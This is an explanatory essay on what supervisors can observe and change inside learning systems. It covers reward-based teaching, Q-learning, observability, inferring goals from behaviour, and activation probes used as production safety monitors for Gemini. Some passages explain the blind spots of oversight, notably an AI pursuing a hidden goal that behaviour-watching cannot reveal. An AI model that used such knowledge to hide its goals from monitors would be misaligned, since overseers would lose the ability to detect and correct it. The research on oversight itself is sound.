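# Internal and external access: what a supervisor can observe and change inside a learning system

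## What is the difference between internal and external access?

A supervisor with external access to a learning system can watch what the system does and influence it from outside, mostly through rewards. A supervisor with internal access can also read or alter the machinery that does the learning. Psychologists and theorists of teaching drew versions of this distinction well before the current AI boom. It now matters in practice because the companies that build AI models have internal access to them, while outside testers can often only send questions and read the answers.

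A trainer teaching a dog to fetch a ball has external access to the dog. The trainer can watch what the dog does and give it treats, but has to guess why it ignores the ball. The dog may be tired, or it may never have connected the ball with the treats. An engineer training a simulated dog, which is a computer program, has internal access. Besides giving simulated treats, the engineer can look up how highly the program currently rates fetching and enter a larger number if the rating is too low.

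In both cases the learning system is the target, and everything around it, including the lawn and the ball, is the environment. The supervisor, also called the "control agent", is a person or another program that observes the target and tries to change what it learns or does.

A simple model of oversight treats both the target and the supervisor as agents. The target has sensors that observe the environment, actuators that act on it, and some mechanism for choosing actions that steer the environment towards a goal. The supervisor's sensors cover the environment, the target's behaviour, and possibly the target's internals. Its actuators work on the target, for example by shutting it down or training it further. The supervisor has to work out what the target is aiming at, and judge whether that outcome would be acceptable, before it happens. Looking inside the target is attractive because information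 about the goal may already be present there before the target acts on it.

A supervisor can have sensors without actuators, or actuators without sensors, so the table treats observing and changing separately. Internal state is whatever the target holds at a given moment, such as the simulated dog's ratings. Learning parameters are the settings that govern how experience changes the target. Internal senses are the signals the target receives about its own condition, such as hunger or remaining battery.

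| | Observing | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Watch what the target does | Block an action, or force a different one |
| Internal state | Read its value table, weights or activations | Overwrite a value, edit weights, alter activations |
| Learning parameters | Read its learning rate, discount factor or exploration rate | Turn these settings up or down |
| Internal senses | Read the target's own hunger, pain or energy signals | Make a low battery register as full |
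| Reward | See what reward the target receives | Give, withhold or resize the reward |

External access covers the rows for behaviour and reward. The three rows in between need internal access.

### A learner small enough to read

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. At each step, the learner is in some state *s* (the ball is on the lawn) and takes an action *a* (fetch). It then receives a numerical reward *r* and enters a new state *s′* (standing beside the trainer, ball in mouth). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Its objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which sometimes means passing up a small reward now.

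Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest methods. The learner keeps a Q-table, with one number for every action in every state. Each number, written Q(s,a), estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking that action in that state. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,·))

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience overrides the old estimate. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 the new experience replaces it entirely. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest number in the table for the new state, which is the learner's own estimate of how well it can do from there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much that future counts. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

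Suppose the entry for fetching is 2, the treat is worth 4, the best entry for the new state is 10, and γ is 0.9. If α is 0.5, the new entry for fetching is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (4 + 0.9 × 10), which is 7.5. If α is 0.1, the same treat raises the entry to only 3.1.

The policy is usually "ε-greedy". With probability 1−ε the learner takes the action with the highest number, and otherwise it picks one of the others at random. The exploration rate ε therefore sets how often the learner tries an action that looks unpromising but may turn out to be good.

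An external supervisor can normally see s, a and s′, since these are events in the world, and it sets r. It can also rearrange the surroundings, which changes what s′ is likely to be. It cannot see or set the Q-table, α, γ or ε, and this makes its job harder. Say the entry for barking at the ball is 8, and the trainer wants a single treat, given the next time the dog fetches, to raise the entry for fetching above that. The treat has to be worth more than 5 if α is 0.5, and more than 53 if α is 0.1. A supervisor that can read the table and the learning parameters can calculate this beforehand, but the trainer has to experiment.

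In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021) studied teachers whose access falls between the trainer's and the engineer's. These teachers have internal access for observing the learner but only external access for changing it. They observe the full Q-table, know the learning rule, and choose rewards by this kind of calculation. Even the most powerful of them, which can dictate the learner's actions and invent the states that follow, can change the table only through the experiences it gives the learner.

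The reverse mixture, in which a supervisor can change what a learner does without observing its internals, is also common. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) identify three points at which an outside helper can alter a reinforcement learner: the reward or state it receives, its internal processing, and its choice of action. They note that the helper may not know the learner's algorithm, weights or settings.

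In a Q-learner, the reward r is the number that the supervisor sends. With a real dog, the trainer controls only the biscuit, and how rewarding it is depends on how hungry the dog is. Conventional reinforcement learning attaches reward to states of the outside world. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) proposes artificial learners that are more like the dog. They also have internal states, and their reward depends on how far these are from a set point. For example, a robot with a set point of 80 per cent battery and a gauge that reads 50 would learn to close the gap of 30. A supervisor that could rewrite the gauge reading could change the robot's reward without changing the battery's charge.

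### Weights, activations and probes

A table works only for small problems. In a large problem, the learner would rarely visit the same state twice, and most entries would stay blank. Larger systems, including the language models behind chatbots, use neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that training changes, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Both are part of its internal state. Engineers often call the weights "parameters", which makes them easy to confuse with learning parameters such as the learning rate α, which controls how much each round of training changes the weights.

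*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes three changing quantities: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state, which reflects its beliefs about the environment, and the parameters of its policy. An external supervisor can observe at most the first. For example, a dog trainer may know that a ball is behind a hedge without knowing whether the dog believes it is there.

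Internal access to a network doesn't settle that question straight away either. An entry in a Q-table comes with a label, because the designer decided that this number is the value of fetching. Activations are long lists of numbers with no labels at all. A common tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts, some harmful and some harmless, through the language model and saved the activations from a middle layer. This gave one list of numbers, xⱼ, for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt. The simplest probe learns its own list of numbers, w, and computes an average over the prompt:

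f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Training adjusts w, and a constant added to f, until the score separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. A score above a chosen threshold can then trigger a safeguard. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes a wider shift from using probes for analysis to using them as production monitors.

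A probe reads the network's activations without changing them. Steering adds something to the activations, or removes something from them, while the network runs, and this changes the output. Editing the weights changes the network for every later input.

### Two meanings of reward modelling

"Reward modelling" can mean learning what ought to be rewarded or inferring what the target already values, and the two tasks can have different answers.

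Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use "reward modeling" to mean learning what ought to be rewarded. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict what the user wants. The reward model then supplies the rewards while the agent trains. This separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The user only has to judge outcomes and does not have to comment on every move, which would be impractical for an agent that needs weeks of play to learn an Atari game. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. None of this requires looking inside the agent. A reward model that scores only outcomes in the world provides what Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, calls a behaviourist reward.

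Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent already values by finding a reward function that would explain examples of its behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) also infers how the agent assumes the task works, because unusual behaviour can come from unusual beliefs as easily as from unusual preferences. The method trains a family of optimal controllers covering many possible tasks, then searches for the settings that best explain the agent's behaviour. In a test on a simulated agent whose true settings the researchers knew, the method recovered them.

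Learning what ought to be rewarded would show whether the dog's trainer minds a ball covered in drool, while inferring what the dog values would show whether it fetches for the biscuit or for the chase. The reward function shows what training pushes the agent towards, and in that sense Leike and colleagues are right to argue that anyone who understands it knows what the agent is optimising for. But if the dog has come to love running for its own sake, the trainer's reward model contains no information about that.

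### The B-brain and the psychology of memory

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, imagined a supervisor with only internal access. In *B-Brains*, section 6.4 of *The Society of Mind*, he divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain connects to the outside world, and the B-brain connects only to the A-brain. The B-brain might notice that the A-brain keeps repeating itself and make it stop, or notice that the A-brain is lost in detail and push it to a higher-level view. In Minsky's account, the B-brain can supervise the A-brain's learning by changing the A-brain directly or by influencing its learning processes. These two methods correspond to the rows for internal state and learning parameters in the table above.

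The B-brain can do this without knowing what A is trying to achieve. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* compares it to a manager who supervises work without understanding it. In Minsky's example of how this goes wrong, A is adding up a long column of numbers, and B interrupts because A appears to be stuck in a loop. The dog trainer would not make that mistake, because the trainer can see the column of numbers, so internal access is not a substitute for external access.

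Research on how people manage their own memory also separates observing from changing. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which oversees it. Information flows from the object-level to the meta-level in monitoring and in the opposite direction in control, which changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself. Control alone returns no information, so an overseer also needs monitoring to learn what its changes did. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" arrangement with monitoring and no control.

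Monitoring can also be wrong. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to study items at their own pace until they were sure they could recall every one. They recalled 49 per cent. Motivation may explain some of the shortfall, as the students could have wanted to leave. Still, they had about the most internal access possible, since they were supervising their own memories, and on average they stopped studying far too early.

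### Degrees of access, and the limits of reading

Most supervisors are somewhere between the dog trainer and the engineer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) sorts teachers by how much they know about the student's learning algorithm. One of its examples shows how much a single unknown setting can matter. Suppose the student fits a straight line through the origin, and the teacher wants it to learn a slope of 2. If the student uses ordinary least squares, one example at the point (1, 2) is enough. If it uses ridge regression, a method that shrinks slopes towards zero, the result depends on a setting λ. When λ is 1, the same point teaches a slope of 1, and the teacher has to show the point (1, 4) instead.

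The teacher of a "clearbox" student knows λ and can calculate the correction. The teacher of a "graybox" student knows that shrinking happens but not how much, and no finite set of examples will let it produce the exact slope. But it can narrow λ down by asking the student for predictions during teaching. The teacher of a "blackbox" student assumes nothing about the algorithm. It supplies training data and sees only how good the result is.

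People who test language models use similar terms with different meanings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of internals such as activations, and white-box access as the full system, including the ability to retrain it. They find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator sees no internals but has deployment records, such as logs, system prompts and traces of the tools the model used. A company that runs someone else's model is typically in this position. So we can tell little about what a supervisor can see from the term "grey-box" alone. The term "white-box"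 also covers both reading and changing the system, although the two can be separated. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that would let evaluators use some white-box tools without direct access to the weights.

A supervisor with complete access to the numbers inside a system may still not understand them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* considers what it would mean to understand a computer chip, a case where engineers already know the answer. A good explanation of the chip describes registers that hold values and a unit that adds them, and mostly ignores the individual transistors. Someone with a perfect recording of every transistor would still have to work out which ones form the registers.

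A supervisor can sometimes change a system it has failed to read. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* reports that probes trained to find a goal inside a small reinforcement learner did no better than a baseline. The researchers then retrained copies of the agent on other objectives and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the copies' 5 million weights into the original. The original then performed as well on the new objectives as the retrained copies did. The researchers had redirected the agent without finding any place where it stored a goal, although they needed the retrained copies to get the new weights.

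## What can a supervisor learn by watching behaviour alone?

A supervisor can watch the target to learn what it does in familiar situations, and can use well-chosen tests to learn how much it knows about its surroundings. Its goals are harder to infer, because very different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour. Some of the target's internal state may also never affect anything the supervisor sees.

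Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and power grids, has an exact test for hidden states of this kind. It comes from Rudolf Kálmán, who introduced the ideas of observability and controllability around 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its full state from its outputs over time.

Take a system whose state is just two numbers. At every step x₁ halves and x₂ grows by 10 per cent, and the supervisor sees only x₁. To apply the test, write down how each reading depends on the starting values of x₁ and x₂. These coefficients form the observability matrix:

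| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 0 |
| Second reading | 0.5 | 0 |

The rank of the matrix is the number of rows that carry independent information. The second row is half of the first, so the rank is 1, and the supervisor would need a rank of 2 to work out both numbers. Waiting doesn't help, since later readings only add more multiples of the first row, such as (0.25, 0). If both numbers start at 1, then after 50 steps the system appears to the supervisor to have come to rest, because x₁ is practically zero, even though x₂ has passed 117.

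A small leak from x₂ into x₁ would let the supervisor work out x₂. Suppose a tenth of x₂ flows into x₁ at each step. The rows are now (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.1), and the rank is 2. If x₁ reads 4 and then 2.3, 2 of the 2.3 is half of the earlier 4. The other 0.3 is a tenth of x₂, so x₂ was 3.

The matching condition for changing a state is controllability, which means that the supervisor's inputs can move the system to any state. In the system without the leak, if the supervisor can add a number of its choice to x₁ alone at each step, its input will never affect x₂. If the same number is added to both x₁ and x₂, the supervisor can set both in two steps, because by the second step the first number's effect has shrunk in x₁ and grown in x₂. But if it still sees only x₁, it won't know what numbers to add.

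The rank test needs a linear system with known rules, but learning systems are rarely linear and their rules are rarely known. The dog from the previous section has the same kind of hidden state, though. Suppose its entry for barking at the ball is 8 and its entry for fetching is 7.9, while a second dog has 8 for barking and 2 for fetching. As long as the entries stay fixed, both dogs bark except when they explore at random. Watching them reveals the favourite action and the exploration rate ε, but not the gap between the entries, which a teacher with access to the Q-table could read directly. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the other settings as before, a single fetch with no treat would make the first dog prefer fetching, while the second would still need a treat worth more than 5.

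### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If every action earns a reward of zero, every policy is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything the target might do. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which policy is best.

A less obvious change uses a function Φ that gives every state a number. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this addition, which they called potential-based shaping, never changes which policy is best, because the added terms cancel along any path. Entering a state adds γΦ for that state, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, which discounting turns into γΦ. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the learner does.

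Suppose Φ is 10 beside the ball and 0 beside the trainer, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the ball earns the dog an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Walking back earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so a dog that feels pleasure on reaching the ball and displeasure on leaving it can behave exactly like a dog that feels neither.

Designers use shaping to give a learner hints without changing what it should end up doing. This works only if the γ in the formula matches the learner's own discount factor. A dog with a γ of 0 would pursue the reward of 9 and ignore the loss that follows. A supervisor with external access cannot read γ.

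Watching a target in many different environments can clear up some of this ambiguity, but only if the target is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, the problem is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They suppose that an observer knows the agent's policy and environment perfectly, so that further watching could add nothing.

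Even this observer cannot tell which reward is right, because for any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. A dog that always fetches may love fetching and plan perfectly, or hate fetching and plan as badly as possible. More generally, a planner p with reward R produces the same behaviour as −p with −R, where −p does for any reward what p would do for its negative. The dog may also want nothing and fetch regardless, which corresponds to a reward of zero and a planner that ignores its reward.

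Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. "Wants nothing and follows this policy regardless" contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest description possible. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

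The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to record which of the agent's actions are mistakes. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would include the size of each such bias. The argument that the true explanation is longer is informal, but the claims about the silly explanations have proofs, which depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language.

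People can work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a plausible goal or a sensible way of pursuing it. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This would rule out the dog that hates fetching. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic, for example when someone who wants to quit smoking lights a cigarette every evening.

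*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* relies on a different assumption, that the agent does what is best according to its own, possibly mistaken, understanding of the task. An agent that planned badly would violate this assumption, and a supervisor could mistake its bad planning for an odd preference. The successful test used about 500 short trips, each with 5 to 15 recorded steps, in which a simulated agent steered to the place where a firefly had flashed. The method also required specifying in advance which family of tasks and rewards to search.

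These results are more worrying for a supervisor of humans or animals than for one that wrote the target's learning algorithm. The designer of a simple Q-learner knows its planner, which picks the action with the highest value in the table for the current state. With a large neural network, the designer knows how training works but usually not how the trained network turns goals into actions, so some of the problem remains.

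### What a capable agent's choices reveal

A supervisor has a better chance of finding out what the target knows, provided it can choose the target's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. They also prove that a supervisor can extract this model from the agent's choices.

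In their method, the supervisor gives the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it attempts. Suppose a simulated dog follows instructions, and a garden gate opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The supervisor doesn't know this figure and wants to learn it from the dog's behaviour. The supervisor tells the dog either to sit and then have the gate open on more than k of the next 20 pushes, or to bark and then have it open on k or fewer. Sitting or barking doesn't affect the gate, but it shows which outcome the dog is aiming for.

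When k is 5, a competent dog sits, because the chance of more than five openings out of 20 is 58 per cent. When k is 6, it barks, because the chance of six or fewer is 61 per cent. The dog switches at about 6 out of 20, so the supervisor can infer that the gate opens about 30 per cent of the time. The supervisor can do the same for every other action in every other state.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, sees the state of the environment fully and doesn't randomise. It can also pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or goals like the dog's. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If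 P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the supervisor's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 0.5 and the agent succeeds as often as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, n must be 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must know a lot about its world if it can pursue long enough goals.

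The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. An agent could be excellent at 51-step goals while knowing almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident, and supervisors often care most about accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that a supervisor can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals it must reach with its next step, because such an agent can behave optimally without knowing any of them.

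An experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so its guarantee did not apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

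Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumptions that the agent never randomises and that it sees its whole environment. Agents that randomise still reveal their world model, as long as δ is below one half. Beyond that point, an agent could choose between sitting and barking by tossing a coin, and its choices would carry no information. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, provided its goals refer to the true state of the world. An agent whose goals refer only to its observations may never need to learn what lies behind them. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

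None of this requires internal access, so the method would work on a system whose weights are private. But it requires more than watching, because the supervisor has to set the agent's goals, which a dog trainer can't do for a dog, and the agent has to pursue them competently. The method also doesn't show what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it uses its information about the world to plan.

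### Predicting choices in a new situation

A supervisor often wants to know what the target will do in an environment it has never been in. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when past behaviour is enough to predict this. They assume, in the supervisor's favour, that the target picks whatever it expects to have the best result, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct for the environment it trained in, and that the supervisor can see both the decisions and how well they turned out.

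In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. Among the rest, each treatment works for a third. The AI then treats patients who also take another drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The training results suggest that it will choose A.

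That guess may be wrong. The other 60 per cent of patients never had good blood pressure during training, so nobody saw how they would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data perfectly. In the first, A would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and B for 20 per cent, while in the second, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, even though their past behaviour would be identical.

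The supervisor can be sure that the AI will avoid B only if A does better even when every unknown case is counted as a failure for A and a success for B. A is known to succeed in 40 per cent of all patients and B in 20 per cent. Outcomes are unknown for 60 per cent of patients, so B could succeed in as many as 80 per cent, and the supervisor can't rule it out. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, A would have succeeded in at least 90 per cent of patients and B in at most 55 per cent, so the supervisor could have ruled B out. With these success rates, the supervisor can rule out B only if more than two thirds of the training patients have good blood pressure.

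A supervisor can predict more when the new situation was common in training. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range of world models it might have. If the AI knows that something has changed but the supervisor has no idea what the change is, past behaviour rules out nothing.

Hidden goals widen the range again. Suppose the AI has learned to aim for its own measure of health, and the supervisor knows only that this agrees with the official measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the official measure counts as healthy. If the AI aimed for the official measure, the supervisor could be sure that it rates A no more than 0.4 below B, on a scale where 1 means that a treatment always works. With the hidden goal, the gap could be as large as 0.64. If the supervisor knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the gap could be as large as 1, the largest possible.

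These are worst-case limits, and many real systems would probably behave as expected. But a supervisor who needs a guarantee can't get one by watching for longer in the old environment. The medical AI already predicted its ordinary patients perfectly, and a world model extracted by the method of Richens and colleagues would describe only those patients. The supervisor still lacks information about what causes what, and getting it requires new experiments, knowledge of how the environment works, or access to the AI's internals.

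### Teachers that test their learners

A teacher only needs to know enough about a learner to choose the next lesson, and it can test the learner. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compared a teacher that knew how the learner worked with a black-box teacher that could only test it. The teacher demonstrated a drive in a simulator, and the learner tried to infer what the teacher valued, such as avoiding pedestrians.

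The simulator had 40 lanes of eight types, with different mixes of cars, stones, grass and pedestrians. The learner could already handle four of the types. After every five demonstrations, the black-box teacher had the learner drive each lane five times. It then picked the demonstration where the reward for the learner's driving seemed to differ most from the reward for the teacher's.

Over ten runs, the black-box teacher was much faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random, and close to the one that knew everything about the learner. On one type of lane it did even better, because it concentrated on the learner's worst mistakes. But Kamalaruban and colleagues counted only demonstrations, not test drives. The learner drove each of 40 lanes five times for every five demonstrations, and those 200 test drives would be a heavy burden on a human.

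In another experiment, the black-box teacher did worse overall than the random one. A new type of lane included a carpool lane, which was worth using unless police were present. The learner could only add up a separate score for each feature of the road, so it could not represent "good, unless there are police". The tests showed large errors there, so the teacher kept demonstrating that type of lane, but the learner made no progress. The tests measured how large the errors were, but not whether the learner could correct them. When the learner could represent more complicated rewards, the problem went away. A teacher that tracked progress might have detected from outside that its demonstrations weren't helping, while one with access to how the learner represented rewards could have determined this before the first lesson.

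Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built teachers that watch how a learner moves and infer its goal and field of view. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe.) Each learner's goal was to open a door of one of four colours, and it had to find the matching key first. Some learners could see a 3 × 3 square of cells, some a 5 × 5 square, and some the whole grid. The teacher watched a learner in an 11 × 11 grid, then chose a demonstration to help it in a 33 × 33 grid. Longer demonstrations lowered the teacher's score, so the best choice was to show that learner only what it needed.

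The teacher starts by treating every combination of goal and eyesight as equally likely. After each move, it multiplies the probability of each combination by how likely a learner of that kind would be to make that move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This requires a model of how learners behave. One teacher had the learner's exact policy, which specifies how a learner with any given goal, eyesight and set of beliefs would act. Another relied only on the assumption that the learner would head efficiently for its goal once it knew where to go. The table gives the average score, which is the learner's reward minus a penalty for the demonstration, over 400 trials for each kind of eyesight.

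| Teacher | 3 × 3 view, full episode | 3 × 3 view, ten actions | 5 × 5 view, full episode | 5 × 5 view, ten actions | Whole grid, full episode | Whole grid, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's policy | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Assumes the learner is efficient | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the learner and picks the best demonstration on average | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

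After a full episode, both teachers that modelled the learner beat the one that ignored it. After only ten actions, the teacher with the rough model did worse than the one that ignored the learner, while the teacher that knew the policy stayed ahead. In one case, a learner looking for the purple key passed close to the yellow one. The teacher with the rough model concluded that the learner was looking for the yellow key and could see the whole grid. The teacher that knew the policy recognised that a learner with that goal and view would have taken a different path. It was not told the learner's goal or field of view, but it knew how learners turn goals into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not know.

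Even a supervisor with a perfect model of how learners act may be unable to tell two kinds of learner apart by watching them. Grislain and colleagues also tested a toy with 20 buttons, three of which played music. Some learners knew from the start that there were exactly three musical buttons, and others didn't know how many there were. In some cases both kinds pressed the same buttons, so the teacher could never be more than 50 per cent sure which kind it was watching. It chose the shorter demonstration, which showed only the three musical buttons, but the learners who didn't know the number needed to see all 20.

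## How far can rewards alone change a learner?

Rewards can teach a simple learner to do anything in any situation, as long as the supervisor can make them large enough and can get the learner into every situation where its behaviour should change. To choose the right size, the supervisor needs numbers from inside the learner. A supervisor without those numbers can often still succeed, but it may need far more time, or rewards much larger than necessary.

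Suppose a simulated dog, which is a Q-learner, is about to take the last action of an episode (one complete run of a task, after which the learner goes back to the start). Its entry for barking is 1.0 and its entry for fetching is 0.2. The supervisor wants fetching to lead by 0.1, so the entry for fetching has to rise to 1.1. Rearranging the Q-learning rule gives the reward that moves an entry to a chosen value v in one step:

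r = (v − (1−α) Q(s,a)) / α − γ max Q(s′,·)

The last term drops out here because no state follows. If the learning rate α is 0.5, the supervisor needs a reward of (1.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.0. If α is 0.1, it needs (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 9.2.

Now suppose the supervisor can't give more than 1.0 at a time. Each reward moves the entry for fetching part of the way towards 1.0, so with α at 0.5 the entry goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. It never passes 1.0, so the dog never comes to prefer fetching. The supervisor could instead lower the entry for barking by giving nothing when the dog barks. That takes three unrewarded barks if α is 0.5 and sixteen if α is 0.1. But it works only if the supervisor controls the whole reward for barking, and a dog that enjoys barking gets some of its reward from the barking itself.

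A supervisor that doesn't know α could give a reward of 9.2 to be safe. If α is 0.5, the entry for fetching jumps to 4.7. The dog fetches, but the inflated entry also makes the actions that lead to this spot look too good until ordinary rewards bring it back down. If the supervisor later wants a different behaviour here, it will have to undo fetching's much larger lead.

### Four teachers with different powers

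Zhang and colleagues worked out how long the best possible teacher needs when it can read the learner's Q-table. Their measure, the teaching dimension, is the expected number of steps for the hardest combination of environment, starting Q-table and target policy. The learner must end up preferring the target policy's action in every state, but the values in its Q-table don't have to be accurate.

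The table compares four levels of power. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode, and ε is the exploration rate. D, the diameter, is the number of steps in the shortest route to the most remote state, and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition between states.

| Teacher | What it controls | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The state, the action, the reward and the next state | S |
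| Level 2 | The same, except that the learner picks its own actions | S(A−1) |
| Level 3 | The reward, and which of the possible next states occurs | At most about SAH × (1/(1−ε))^D |
| Level 4 | Only the reward | At most about SAH × (1/(p(1−ε)))^D |

The level 1 result is easy to prove. In the worst case, the learner starts with the wrong favourite action in every state. Each step changes only one entry in the table, so the teacher needs at least one step per state. One step per state is also enough, because the teacher can make the learner take the wanted action, give a reward that makes it the favourite, and move on to a state it hasn't taught yet.

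A level 2 teacher has to wait for the learner to act. Suppose the dog has four possible actions, ranks fetching last, and never explores. It tries its favourite action, and the teacher punishes it enough to push that action below fetching. The same happens with the next two actions, so the dog must visit the state three times before fetching ranks first. With A actions, it takes A−1 visits.

Exploration both helps and hinders the teacher. The dog may fetch by chance, which lets the teacher finish with one huge reward, but it may also waste visits on actions the teacher has already pushed down. Zhang and colleagues show that these effects cancel exactly when the wanted action starts as the dog's lowest-ranked, so the expected number of visits is A−1 whatever the exploration rate. With 10 states and 4 actions, a level 1 teacher therefore needs 10 steps and a level 2 teacher needs 30.

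The other two teachers can't teleport the learner, so they have to lead it to each state. Zhang and colleagues use an environment they call a peacock to prove that this can be very slow. A chain of states (the neck) leads to a fan of states (the tail), and any wrong move along the neck drops the learner into a dead end for the rest of the episode. If the neck is 10 steps long and ε is 0.1, a learner that already prefers the right move everywhere reaches the tail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The level 3 teacher therefore needs about 2.9 attempts on average for each visit to the tail. If the right move also works only half the time, the level 4 teacher needs about 2,900. Each state in the tail needs up to A−1 visits.

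The lower bounds from the peacock nearly match the upper bounds in the table, which come from a teaching method that works in any environment of this kind. For each state in turn, the method first teaches the learner a route there, even if this means rewarding moves that the final policy excludes, and then teaches the wanted action. It orders the states so that later routes avoid finished states, which prevents new lessons from undoing earlier ones.

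Two features of the set-up make the numbers look worse than they would often be in practice. First, the teacher must get every state right, including states the learner will almost never visit. A mistake in one of those states would barely affect an ordinary measure of performance, and some learners can reach nearly optimal performance by themselves without needing a number of steps exponential in D. Second, the set-up allows states that are very hard to reach. If every state is reasonably easy to reach, even the level 4 teacher needs only about SAH steps, and it can then teach simple greedy learners that would never find the best policy on their own.

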